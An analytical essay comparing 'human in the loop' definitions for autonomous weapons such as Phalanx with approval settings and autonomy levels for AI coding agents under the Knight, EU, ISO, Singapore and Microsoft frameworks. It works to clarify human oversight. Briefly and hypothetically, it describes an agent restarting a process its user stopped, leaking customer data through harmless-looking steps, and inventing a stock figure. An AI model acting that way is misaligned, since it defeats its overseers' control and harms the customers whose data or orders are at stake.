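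Even a person who watches in real time may be too slow to intervene. Kobi Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, argues that a person on the loop of an active system will almost certainly be unable to pause, question and stop it as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Leins may be right about fast weapons, but her argument is less convincing for an agent whose deployments wait in a queue overnight.

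### Phalanx in manual and automatic mode

A ship's crew can move between being in the loop and on the loop by changing the mode of Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer selects the threat, fires, and assesses whether the threat has been destroyed, but the operator can override the gun and stop the attack. When the gun is used against a single incoming missile, the operator is in the loop in manual mode and at most on the loop in automatic mode.

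The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, lists a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, and a magazine capacity of 1,550 rounds. At that rate the gun would empty its magazine in about 21 seconds, which leaves little time for an override.

But a person has to put Phalanx into automatic mode. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the operator normally controls the gun directly and switches to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. The operator is in the loop for the process that begins with that switch, since no automatic firing happens without it.

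Drone Wars' *Meaning-less human control* (2021) points out that many air-defence systems have a similar pair of modes. According to an account of the Patriot missile system published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the semi-automatic mode continues the development of older systems and keeps the operator in the loop, but there is "a discontinuity" between it and the automatic mode. This fits the idea of a difference in kind, although the account is mainly about a jump in what the system could do.

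The two modes of Phalanx have failed in opposite ways. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The captain said he had kept the gun in manual so that it wouldn't fire on friendly aircraft or ships, and that he couldn't switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The U.S. Naval Institute has published a different account, in which the crew put the gun in "standby mode" during the attack. In both accounts, the gun seems to have needed a further human action before it would fire.

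In 1991, during the Gulf War, the crew of USS *Jarrett* had set their Phalanx gun to engage automatically, so it could fire without anyone's approval. As The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts, the gun locked on to chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Waiting for approval can still be deadly for a ship under missile attack, although designers of software agents tend to assume that treating silence as a no is safest.

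A human in the loop can also make the wrong decision. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for a gunnery exercise. A review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, according to the National Security Journal. Both crew members of the aircraft ejected and survived.

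C-RAM is a US Army gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. DiNapoli writes that an operator certifies each target but typically has only a small window before the gun fires hundreds of rounds, and that some people therefore consider the operator out of the loop. Under the causal definition, the operator is in the loop if the gun can't fire without the certification, even if certifying takes half a second, and regardless of whether that is enough time to judge the target.

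### One approval for 50 actions

Suppose the coding agent lists 50 customer records to delete as duplicates, and the owner approves the whole list with one click. The agent deletes nothing without that click, so the owner is in the loop for the batch and for each deletion in it. After the click, the deletions run by default. If the owner notices a mistake after record 20 and can still press stop, the owner is on the loop for the remaining 30.

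This assumes that the agent does exactly what the owner saw. If the 12th deletion fails and the agent chooses different records, the list the owner approved no longer matches what the agent is deleting. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a technical remedy in which the system stores the complete tool call, including its arguments, while it waits for an answer, then resumes from that stored version. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, so the approval holds up only that call.

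Batch approvals often don't specify a fixed list of actions. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an engineer approves a plan and the agent then makes each change without asking again. The plan might name every file and every change, or it might only propose to "fix the time-zone handling". In both cases no edit happens without the engineer's approval, so the definition, read literally, puts the engineer in the loop for every edit. But with the vaguer plan, the agent chooses what to edit after the approval, much as the munition without a link chooses a radar after launch. If we describe only the process after the approval, the engineer is at most on the loop.

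*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that products commonly let users save an approval for the rest of a session or permanently. Each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent can take more actions without asking. The user is in the loop for the first such action and, at most, on the loop for later ones.

### A watcher who does nothing

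Suppose an operator watches a munition approach a radar, sees nothing wrong and deliberately does not press the cancel button. For Baum and Laux, whether the operator contributed to the strike depends on whether the strike needed the operator's endorsement. If it did, the operator is in the loop, however routine the endorsement has become. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), by contrast, rates an agent's real autonomy as higher than its settings suggest when people approve as a formality.

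If the strike didn't need the operator's approval, the operator made no difference to it by not intervening. The munition would have hit the same radar at the same moment if the operator had been asleep. Baum and Laux still think watching has a point, because an attentive operator would have stopped a bad strike. A strike that went as planned can't show whether its operator would have done so.

### Approval by another model

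Some companies might have a second AI model approve the deployment instead of the shop owner. The agent still can't deploy until the second model approves. But H in the definitions is a human, so nobody is in the loop for that deployment. The owner is on the loop if they have time to overrule the second model before the release. GitHub already lets companies use outside services to approve deployments automatically.

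A system labeled "human-in-the-loop" may approve some actions without a person. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate approval service that many agents could share. An agent sends the service its proposed action and criteria for deciding whether a person or the system should approve it. If the criteria don't call for a person, the service can return an automated decision. Cheng and Cheng call the whole service "human-in-the-loop", though the answer it returns records whether a human or an automated process made the decision.

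If the service handles 300 requests and sends 20 of them to the owner, the owner is in the loop for those 20, but the service chooses which ones to send. If it wrongly classes a dangerous deletion as routine, the owner never gets the request. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that the system can safely automate them, which would leave the owner with fewer requests to approve over time. This is reasonable if the owner read the earlier requests carefully, but less so if the owner approved them just to clear the queue.

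### The choice of process

Like the older loop terms, the causal definitions give different answers for different processes. This is their main difficulty, and Baum and Laux accept it. The table below shows the answers for the munition and the coding agent, assuming that the agent's owner can interrupt an edit and must approve a deployment.

| Process | If the person does nothing | Person's position |
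|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file | The edit goes ahead | On the loop |
| The agent deploys a version | Nothing is released | In the loop |
| The whole repair, from the owner's request to release | The work never starts | In the loop |
| A munition with a confirmation link attacks a radar | No attack | In the loop |
| A munition with a cancel link attacks a radar | The attack goes ahead | On the loop |
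| A munition without a link attacks a radar | The attack goes ahead | Neither, for that attack |
| The whole flight of the munition without a link | No launch | In the loop |

Some processes fit neither definition as a whole. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes agents that block some actions outright, allow others automatically and send the rest to a person. If we treat all of an agent's tool calls as one process, some runs need the person and some don't. The person is then neither in the loop, which requires being necessary in every run, nor on the loop, which requires being unnecessary in every default run. We have to apply the definitions to each kind of call separately.

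The terms are also easy to abuse because people can choose which process they describe. DiNapoli quotes James Baker's argument that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the system. That is true if the process includes writing the code, but it is then true of every weapon and every agent, so requiring a human in the loop in this sense would not rule out any of them.

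One way to limit the abuse is to choose where the process starts and ends according to the rule's purpose. It should end with the effect people are worried about, such as a strike or a release to customers, and start late enough that what is at stake is known. For a rule about which radar gets hit, a process that starts before launch is too long, because the operator doesn't yet know which radar that will be. The launch decision is the right one to examine if the rule only covers whether to send munitions into an area at all.

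### Horowitz's case for dropping the terms

Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, thinks it may be time to stop using the loop terms for autonomous weapons. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz says its drafters left the words out on purpose. Officials still keep citing such a requirement, and he thinks this discourages the armed forces from developing weapons that the policy allows.

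Horowitz mainly argues that "human in the loop" confuses two levels of decision: a commander's decision to use force and approve a mission, and tactical decisions about a particular weapon and target. He imagines a missile with an AI-enabled seeker that a crew fires at enemy aircraft where communications don't work. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but no one can overrule it once it starts looking for a target. He sees human judgment at both levels, as with existing radar-guided missiles. The phrase suggests continuous supervision of the weapon itself, which many conventional weapons don't have either.

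In a harder example, a commander sends uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, and the aircraft launch missiles when they identify one. Horowitz holds the commander responsible for that use of force. He would rather officials talked about human responsibility for the use of force, which he says always exists, than about a loop. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons. Given how destructive they are, he finds the American commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions arguably sensible, though awkwardly worded.

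Much of this confusion goes away if people name the process and its default. In the missile example, no mission happens unless the commander authorises it, and no launch happens unless the operator fires. After launch, the missile attacks whatever target it identifies, and nobody can stop it. The commander and the operator are therefore in the loop for their own decisions, but no human is in or on the loop for the missile's choice of target. These statements are compatible, and together they are more informative than Horowitz's preferred phrase, "there is always a human responsible". That phrase applies equally to a missile that a pilot aims at one aircraft and to a missile that finds its own target, so it can't make the distinction that the Pentagon's own definitions depend on.

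The reply doesn't quite justify keeping the terms, because once a rule names the process and the default, "in the loop" adds very little. A shop could write that its agent may not deploy a version unless the owner has approved that version, and that an unanswered request counts as a refusal. Horowitz could accept that rule without changing his mind about the vocabulary.

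## How definitions for AI agents divide up autonomy

The loop terms describe a person's position for one process at a time. Many developers and regulators describe a whole AI agent by giving it a level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". It sets out five levels, each named after the user's role, and Singapore's government has since drawn on them.

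### Five roles for the user

| Knight level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plans the work, and starts or approves each of the agent's actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
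| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same example, in which a user asks an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user and agent divide up a plan, so the agent might summarise reports while the user analyses data. At level 3, the agent writes the plan and does the research, and the user can pause it and comment. At level 4, the agent shows the user its plan only for information, then consults the user when it needs a password or confirmation of the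 report's format. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report.

The model and its tools are the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

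Agents near both ends of the scale need the user's approval. A level 1 agent can't carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them, and a level 4 agent needs approval for consequential actions. To tell an agent's level, we need to know how often it asks for approval and how much else the user contributes, not just whether it asks. For example, a level 3 agent writing a report might ask what the readers need, while a level 4 agent would pick a format itself and ask only for approval.

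A low autonomy level also doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues count any "entity, human or AI" that makes the initial request as a user. If a planning agent directs the online shop's coding agent one step at a time, the coding agent is at level 1, even if no human has seen any of its work.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company could issue it. The developer would hand over a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

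A change to the agent could invalidate the certificate. If the shop's developer gave the coding agent a tool for changing the customer database, the agent might need approval in situations the issuer never tested, so the developer would have to renew the certificate. Certificates might also help people who combine agents from different developers. A system of only level 1 agents would stall because they would all be waiting for instructions. A system of only level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

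Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen accuracy. If it falls short, a standby user helps, first by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches that accuracy. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to succeed.

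This test doesn't fit well with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose the coding agent fails the first round. Its developer may have made it wait for an approval that never came, or it may not have found the bug. Both failures look the same, but only the first reflects a decision about the user's role. An agent given a better model could also move from level 3 to level 5 because it no longer needs advice, even though the user can intervene in as many ways as before.

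A certificate would also be a weak indicator of danger by itself, as an example in the same paper suggests. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to earn money autonomously as a warning sign. By that standard, a level 5 agent that earns money alone would look riskier than a level 4 agent that can't do so without its user, even though the two are about equally risky if the level 4 agent needs only one simple approval.

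### The EU, American and international definitions

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act doesn't list any levels. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the phrase means that a system has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

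The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in its input can still qualify if it then generates an output that nobody exactly specified. The threshold depends on what the system can do, and it is very low. A program that only makes recommendations can have enough autonomy to meet it, and the shop's agent meets it in any configuration.

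The phrase therefore helps determine whether the Act applies, but it doesn't sort systems by how dangerous they are. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended use, such as screening job applicants. Article 14 requires human oversight to be proportionate to a system's autonomy, among other factors, but it doesn't provide a scale for autonomy either.

The definition in Article 3(1) also covers only outputs, which it lists as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In an agent, the program around the model turns some of these outputs into actions. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and from its action, and want controls that apply at the moment of action. When the coding agent writes a request to deploy, that text is an output, and customers are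 affected only when the software is released.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the same phrase about varying levels of autonomy in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and also left the levels undefined.

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, takes almost the opposite approach. It reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. Everything below that is some degree of automation, up to full automation, in which the system performs its entire mission without outside help. This definition also depends on a capability, but one that few systems would have. The loitering munition without a radio link chooses which radar to attack but can't decide to attack something other than radars, so it is automated, not autonomous. The coding agent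 is also automated as long as it sticks to the checkout. It might qualify as autonomous if it redefined its own task, but its owner would probably consider that a malfunction.

### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers guidance to organisations that deploy AI agents. It defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. It defines autonomy as the "degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal", which depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved.

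IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and action-space with two software agents. One can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything, so it has a good deal of autonomy but a small action-space. The other can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure, so it has a large action-space but little autonomy.

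For human involvement, IMDA cites the Knight paper but reduces its five levels to four degrees:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over or pause it at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent asks for approval only when something fails or a step is critical, for example a payment over a preset limit or the deletion of a database.
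- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

These degrees describe a user's role, as the Knight levels do. But IMDA's definition of autonomy also includes the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, which can change how autonomous an agent is judged to be. Suppose an agent reconciles the shop's accounts every night by a fixed procedure and never contacts anyone. It is at or near level 5 on the Knight scale because no user is involved, but under IMDA's definition the fixed procedure limits its autonomy.

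The framework's advice on when to require approval depends on actions and their consequences. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user chooses. If the supervisors are unreachable, the system should refuse by default. IMDA's risk assessment treats autonomy as making errors more likely, while the severity of an error depends on factors such as what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. Two agents with equal autonomy could therefore need very different controls.

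### Permission modes in coding agents

Products rarely specify an autonomy level, but they have settings for what the agent may do without asking. CodeBuddy, the coding agent of the Chinese company Tencent, can plan, write, test and deploy code. The table shows its default settings, taken from a case study in IMDA's framework, and the user's position under the causal definitions of the loop.

| Action | Default setting | User's position |
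|---|---|---|
| Read or list files | No approval | On the loop at most |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for that session | In the loop for the first edit, then on the loop at most |
| Run a command | Approval, permanent for that project or command | In the loop the first time, then on the loop at most |
| Make a network request | Approval | In the loop |
| Use an external tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny | Depends on the rule |

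The rows also fall under different degrees in IMDA's scheme. Reading files belongs under "human observes". Editing requires the user's approval at first, then moves towards "human observes" for the rest of the session. The Knight levels describe the whole product. With these defaults, CodeBuddy seems closest to level 4, since it works alone between requests and lets the user decide which actions need approval.

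But Tencent lets each user or organisation change the defaults for a project. They might choose permissive settings for a prototype with no access to live systems and strict ones for a project with access to customer data. If a user required approval for every action, the same product would be near level 1. CodeBuddy can also require new approval for a command the user has already allowed. For example, if a user has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy's monitoring can trigger a new approval request. The user's position then depends partly on what the monitoring detects.

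Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has settings that reduce the user's involvement further. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), an essay on software engineering, describes a "Goal mode" in which Codex repeatedly plans, acts, tests and reviews its work until it meets a measurable condition. If nobody has to approve anything in between, the user is on the loop at most, and the closest Knight level is 5. With Codex's "Auto-review", a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval for actions at the edge of what Codex may do. These actions still wait for approval, but no human is in the loop, and in Singapore's terms the human observes.

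Changing one setting can be enough to change an agent's level. Feng and colleagues placed Devin at level 4 in June 2025. By default, Devin starts after thirty seconds even if the user hasn't approved its plan. A user who turns this default off, so that Devin has to wait for approval, is closer to the consultant's role at level 3.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its own models. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bars models from resisting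 shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to the technology magazine THE Journal.

These requirements concern how a model responds to human control, not how often a person exercises it, so they don't place an agent on any scale of autonomy. A model that accepts shutdown could run for ten hours without consulting anyone, and a model that asks about every step could still resist being stopped.

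Other definitions take that response for granted. At Knight level 5, the off-switch is the user's only means of control, so it has to work. For a munition, that depends mostly on the radio link and the hardware. For an agent with a command line, it also depends on the agent's behaviour, because the agent could in principle restart a process that its user has stopped. Feng and colleagues regard it as typical of level 5 that an agent keeps trying other approaches when it runs into an obstacle. The rule about failing a task in Microsoft's draft would limit this by requiring the agent to give up if the obstacle were a rule.

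### Weapons categories and agent categories

The table below matches four versions of the munition with four ways of running the coding agent.

| Munition | US weapons category | Similar coding agent | Knight level | Singapore's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks one radar that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Makes an edit that the user dictated | 1, operator | Agent proposes, human operates |
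| Finds a radar, and the operator must confirm the attack | Semi-autonomous | Prepares a release, and the owner must approve it | 4, approver | Agent operates, human approves |
| Finds and attacks a radar, and the operator can cancel | Operator-supervised autonomous | Releases new versions unless the owner stops it | Closest to 5, observer | Agent operates, human observes |
| Finds and attacks a radar with no link to the operator | Autonomous, unsupervised | Releases new versions with no way to stop it | None | Agent operates, human observes |

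A semi-autonomous weapon can correspond to level 1 or level 4 on the Knight scale, so the same arrangement can sound much more autonomous in one field than in the other. If the operator has to confirm each attack, the munition does not need the senior review that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons. An agent that needs approval for each release is one step below the top of the Knight scale, and people who use that scale would expect it to have fairly strict controls.

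The munition without a link falls outside the scale, because even a level 5 agent has an off-switch. Levels 2 and 3 have no counterpart among the weapons, since a munition doesn't draft a plan with its operator or ask what the operator would prefer.

### Where the match fails

**Engagement.** The weapons definitions depend on a moment when the weapon attacks. An agent that makes 300 tool calls in an hour has no single equivalent moment. A release, a deletion, a payment or an email to a customer might each count. IMDA's list of actions that need approval is in effect an attempt to create such moments. Someone has to write that list, and something has to recognise when an action is on it. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. Sometimes the type of action doesn't show whether it needs a person's attention. One of IMDA's examples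 of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Picking a route is routine, and this choice stands out only when compared with the median.

Harm from an agent can accumulate through a series of steps that each look harmless. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure and then orders far too much or too little in later steps. Those orders may be sensible given the figure.

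The shop's agent could leak data in a similar way. It might read some customer records to find out which discount codes fail, copy a few into a log to compare them, and later send the log to an outside error-reporting service. Reading the records changes nothing, and developers write logs and send error reports all the time, but the customers' details would have left the company. A person who approved only the last call might see a routine upload, and would need to know where the log's contents came from to object.

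To defend against attackers, IMDA suggests tracing how untrusted data can move through all of an agent's workflows. This fits the problem better than judging each call separately, but it has no equivalent in the definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon's operators can cause harm that adds up over many strikes, but each strike is still an event that somebody can count.

**The overseer's interests.** The user of an agent often both benefits from its work and is the only person checking it, whereas a munition's operator works under a commander, and other people usually have a say in which targets are lawful. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user pursues a goal of their own while granting permissions, judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and foreseeing its possible consequences. The shop's owner has a reason to click "approve" because they want the checkout working before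 the weekend, but the customers whose records are at risk have no part in the decision.

Dayos, an enterprise software company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, separates the roles of requester and approver for some jobs but not for others. Its agent handles all of the company's internal IT requests. For a password reset, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, with no engineer involved. Dayos accepts this because it regards all actions of this kind as reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For a harder problem, such as a failed connection between two systems, a qualified engineer has to approve the repair and, unlike the employee confirming a password reset, has the job of judging it.

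**Products and actions.** A level usually describes a whole product, while the risk comes from particular actions. For weapons the two are nearly the same, since a munition has only one action that matters. Dayos sorts its agent's work by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests are fully automated, 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include releases to live systems and changes to security settings. No single level describes this agent well. Level 5 would wrongly and alarmingly suggest that it makes releases to live systems on its own, and level 4 would be wrong for most of its work, which is fully automated.

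### Which definitions call the coding agent autonomous

Suppose the shop's agent reads, edits and tests without asking. In one case, it needs the owner's approval for each release. In the other, it releases new versions by itself, though the owner can interrupt it.

| Definition | What decides the answer | Must ask before a release | Releases without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some independence from human involvement | Autonomous enough for the Act | Autonomous enough for the Act |
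| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change its own goal or domain of use | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Knight levels | The user's role | Level 4 | Closest to level 5 |
| Singapore's framework | Freedom to choose steps, and human involvement | Fairly autonomous | More autonomous |
| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Who selects what the system acts on | Semi-autonomous for releases, autonomous for edits | Operator-supervised autonomous |
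| Causal definitions of the loop | Whether the action needs a person | Owner in the loop for releases | Owner on the loop |
| Microsoft's draft code | Whether the model accepts control | No answer | No answer |

The EU and ISO definitions differ on whether the agent is autonomous, but neither distinguishes between its two versions, so neither can support a rule that an agent must ask before it releases anything. The American standards institute's wording has the same limitation as the EU's. The other definitions that give an answer do distinguish between the versions, because they depend on what the owner does or on who chose the thing the agent acts on.

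The second version doesn't quite fit the Knight scale. A level 5 agent "does not require, and comes with no means for, user involvement", apart from the off-switch. The shop's agent doesn't require the owner's involvement, but the owner can still interrupt it and send it new instructions. Many agents probably work like this, and the scale has no level for them because it assumes that an agent that doesn't need user involvement doesn't allow it either.

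The analogy with Directive 3000.09 is the loosest of these tests. It works for a release because the owner approves one particular version, much as an operator confirms an attack on one particular radar. It works less well for edits because the agent may reverse them a minute later when a test fails.

### The case for and against levels

Levels are easy to remember and let people compare products without reading their settings. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the Knight levels. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for a scale that supports both regulation and industry practice where safety matters.

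A large company also has practical reasons to use levels. The drug maker MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, provides agents to 75,000 employees and can't review every agent equally closely, so it uses five levels of agency that take into account permissions and data access as well as human oversight. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the highest need further technical review. Before MSD allows the most autonomous agents, it wants software that enforces its policies while they run. Misclassifying an agent matters less here, because the level only determines how closely MSD reviews it.

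Autonomy levels are less comparable than they seem, because there are several scales and they use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes the Knight levels and an older scheme by Morris and colleagues. The older scheme names the AI's role, with "AI as a consultant" at level 2 and "AI as a collaborator" at level 3. The Knight scheme names the user's role instead, with the user as a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A buyer who hears that an agent is at "the consultant level" can't tell whether the agent advises the user or the user advises the agent.

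Sources disagree even about the top of the scale. The same survey includes a claim that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had already listed two research systems at level 5. The TrustX framework borrows level 5 but describes the user as only able to monitor the agent. It does not mention the off-switch, the one control that Feng and colleagues insist on at that level.

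Osmani objects that a single scale combines how far one agent goes by itself with how many agents somebody runs at once. A developer might supervise one agent closely or have twenty working on separate tasks, and the second arrangement creates problems that no description of a single agent covers, such as two agents making conflicting changes. Osmani nevertheless offers a six-step ladder, numbered 0 to 5, in which level 4 means several agents working in parallel, whereas level 4 on the Knight scale means the user is an approver.

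A single level also hides how people and agents divide the work. Osmani cites an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions while Claude did about 80% of the execution. The typical user therefore seems to be an operator or a collaborator in planning but closer to an approver in execution. The same objection to the ten-level scale of automation led Parasuraman and colleagues to give each function its own level.

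Mitchell and colleagues instead criticize descriptions of the user's changing role for leaving out how much mental work each role takes. On the Knight scale, the user appears to do less at each higher level. But an approver has to judge each request as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. The approver may have to reconstruct this context from a short message, whereas a user who worked alongside the agent would already know much of it. Moving from level 2 to level 4 can therefore make each remaining decision harder.

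A definition could keep the levels but assign them to kinds of action, as Dayos does with its three tiers. This is less simple, since a product would no longer have one level, but it ties each level to the actions that carry the risk. It would still not account for the circumstances in which an action happens. Osmani would give an agent more freedom to rewrite a payment system that has strong tests and an easy way back to the old version than to automate documentation when there is no authoritative text to check it against. The payment system sounds more dangerous, but people would find a mistake there sooner and could undo it.

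## Decisions made in advance

Often nobody can approve an action at the moment it happens, so a person decides beforehand and leaves the details to the machine. The operator of the munition without a link chooses a type of radar and a box on a map. The shop owner who clicks "always allow" permits commands that the agent hasn't written yet. Every order leaves something open, even an order to fire at one tank, because the person giving it doesn't choose where on the tank the shell will land. It is hard to say how specific the earlier decision must be for the later act to still count as that person's.

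### Groups of targets and classes of targets

The US directive lets operators of semi-autonomous weapons select a "specific target group" instead of individual targets. Its examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but notes that the Pentagon doesn't say how tightly bound a group must be.

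In Geneva, in den Bosch made a similar distinction between a group that the attackers have picked out and a class within which the system picks. Norway's delegate had tried to make this distinction usable a few days earlier, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On Norway's reading, a vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group because its members are together in space and time, even though nobody has singled out each tank. Sharing a trait, such as being an enemy vehicle, isn't enough to make vehicles a specific group.

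Under Norway's reading, a weapon sent after three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would still count as autonomous, even if the operator had identified each of them, because they are neither one target nor one group. This is odd, since that operator has decided more about who will be hit than one who picked a convoy. The US wording avoids the problem by allowing for several individual targets.

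Delegates also disagreed about whether choosing the target was enough. Brazil and Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also settled the conditions of the engagement. Israel's delegate replied that a human has made the critical judgment once the attackers have determined the target. China's delegate objected to a proposal about the "moment of engagement" because operators of passively activated weapons, which have existed since the First World War, can't know that moment beforehand. Singapore's delegate suggested referring to "anticipated circumstances" because an operator can set mission parameters but can't determine the weather or what the enemy does. When in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding on the last day, he explained a specific group by who had determined it and didn't mention timing.

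Singapore's point also applies to agents. A decision made in advance is based on the circumstances someone expects, so it can stop fitting the facts even if no one changes it.

### The tank formation that scatters

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. The article leaves open whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then violated the laws of war.

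The commander identified these tanks by their location at a certain time, and that description no longer fits them. A tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes at 30 km/h, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, not much smaller than the munition's 400-square-kilometre box. A drone that searches this circle for anything resembling a tank is choosing from a class of targets, even if its orders specify particular tanks. It might hit a tank from another unit, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

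Suppose instead that the reconnaissance aircraft had followed each tank as it left and kept sending its position to the drones. The drones would then only have to reach tanks that the commander had already selected. The drones and the order could be the same in both cases, but without the tracking, nothing would connect the tank under attack with the tank the commander chose.

A commander could deal with some of this beforehand by specifying when the selection lapses. The order might allow an attack only if at least five tanks are within 500 metres of one another and within 2 km of the reported position, and otherwise send the drones home. The enemy could then defeat the attack by dispersing, but the limits would at least keep an order to attack one formation from becoming a general permission to hunt tanks.

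### A missile that nobody can recall

Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that finds its target after launch and accepts no further orders, which leaves even less room for correction. In his view, it differs from the AIM-120, an existing radar-guided missile, only in having a smarter seeker.

The comparison is convincing if the crew knows that every aircraft the seeker could find is an enemy, and so doesn't much mind which one the missile hits. If an airliner or a friendly aircraft might be in the same airspace, the seeker has to distinguish it from an enemy, which nobody has done for that particular aircraft. A smarter seeker then takes over more of the decision.

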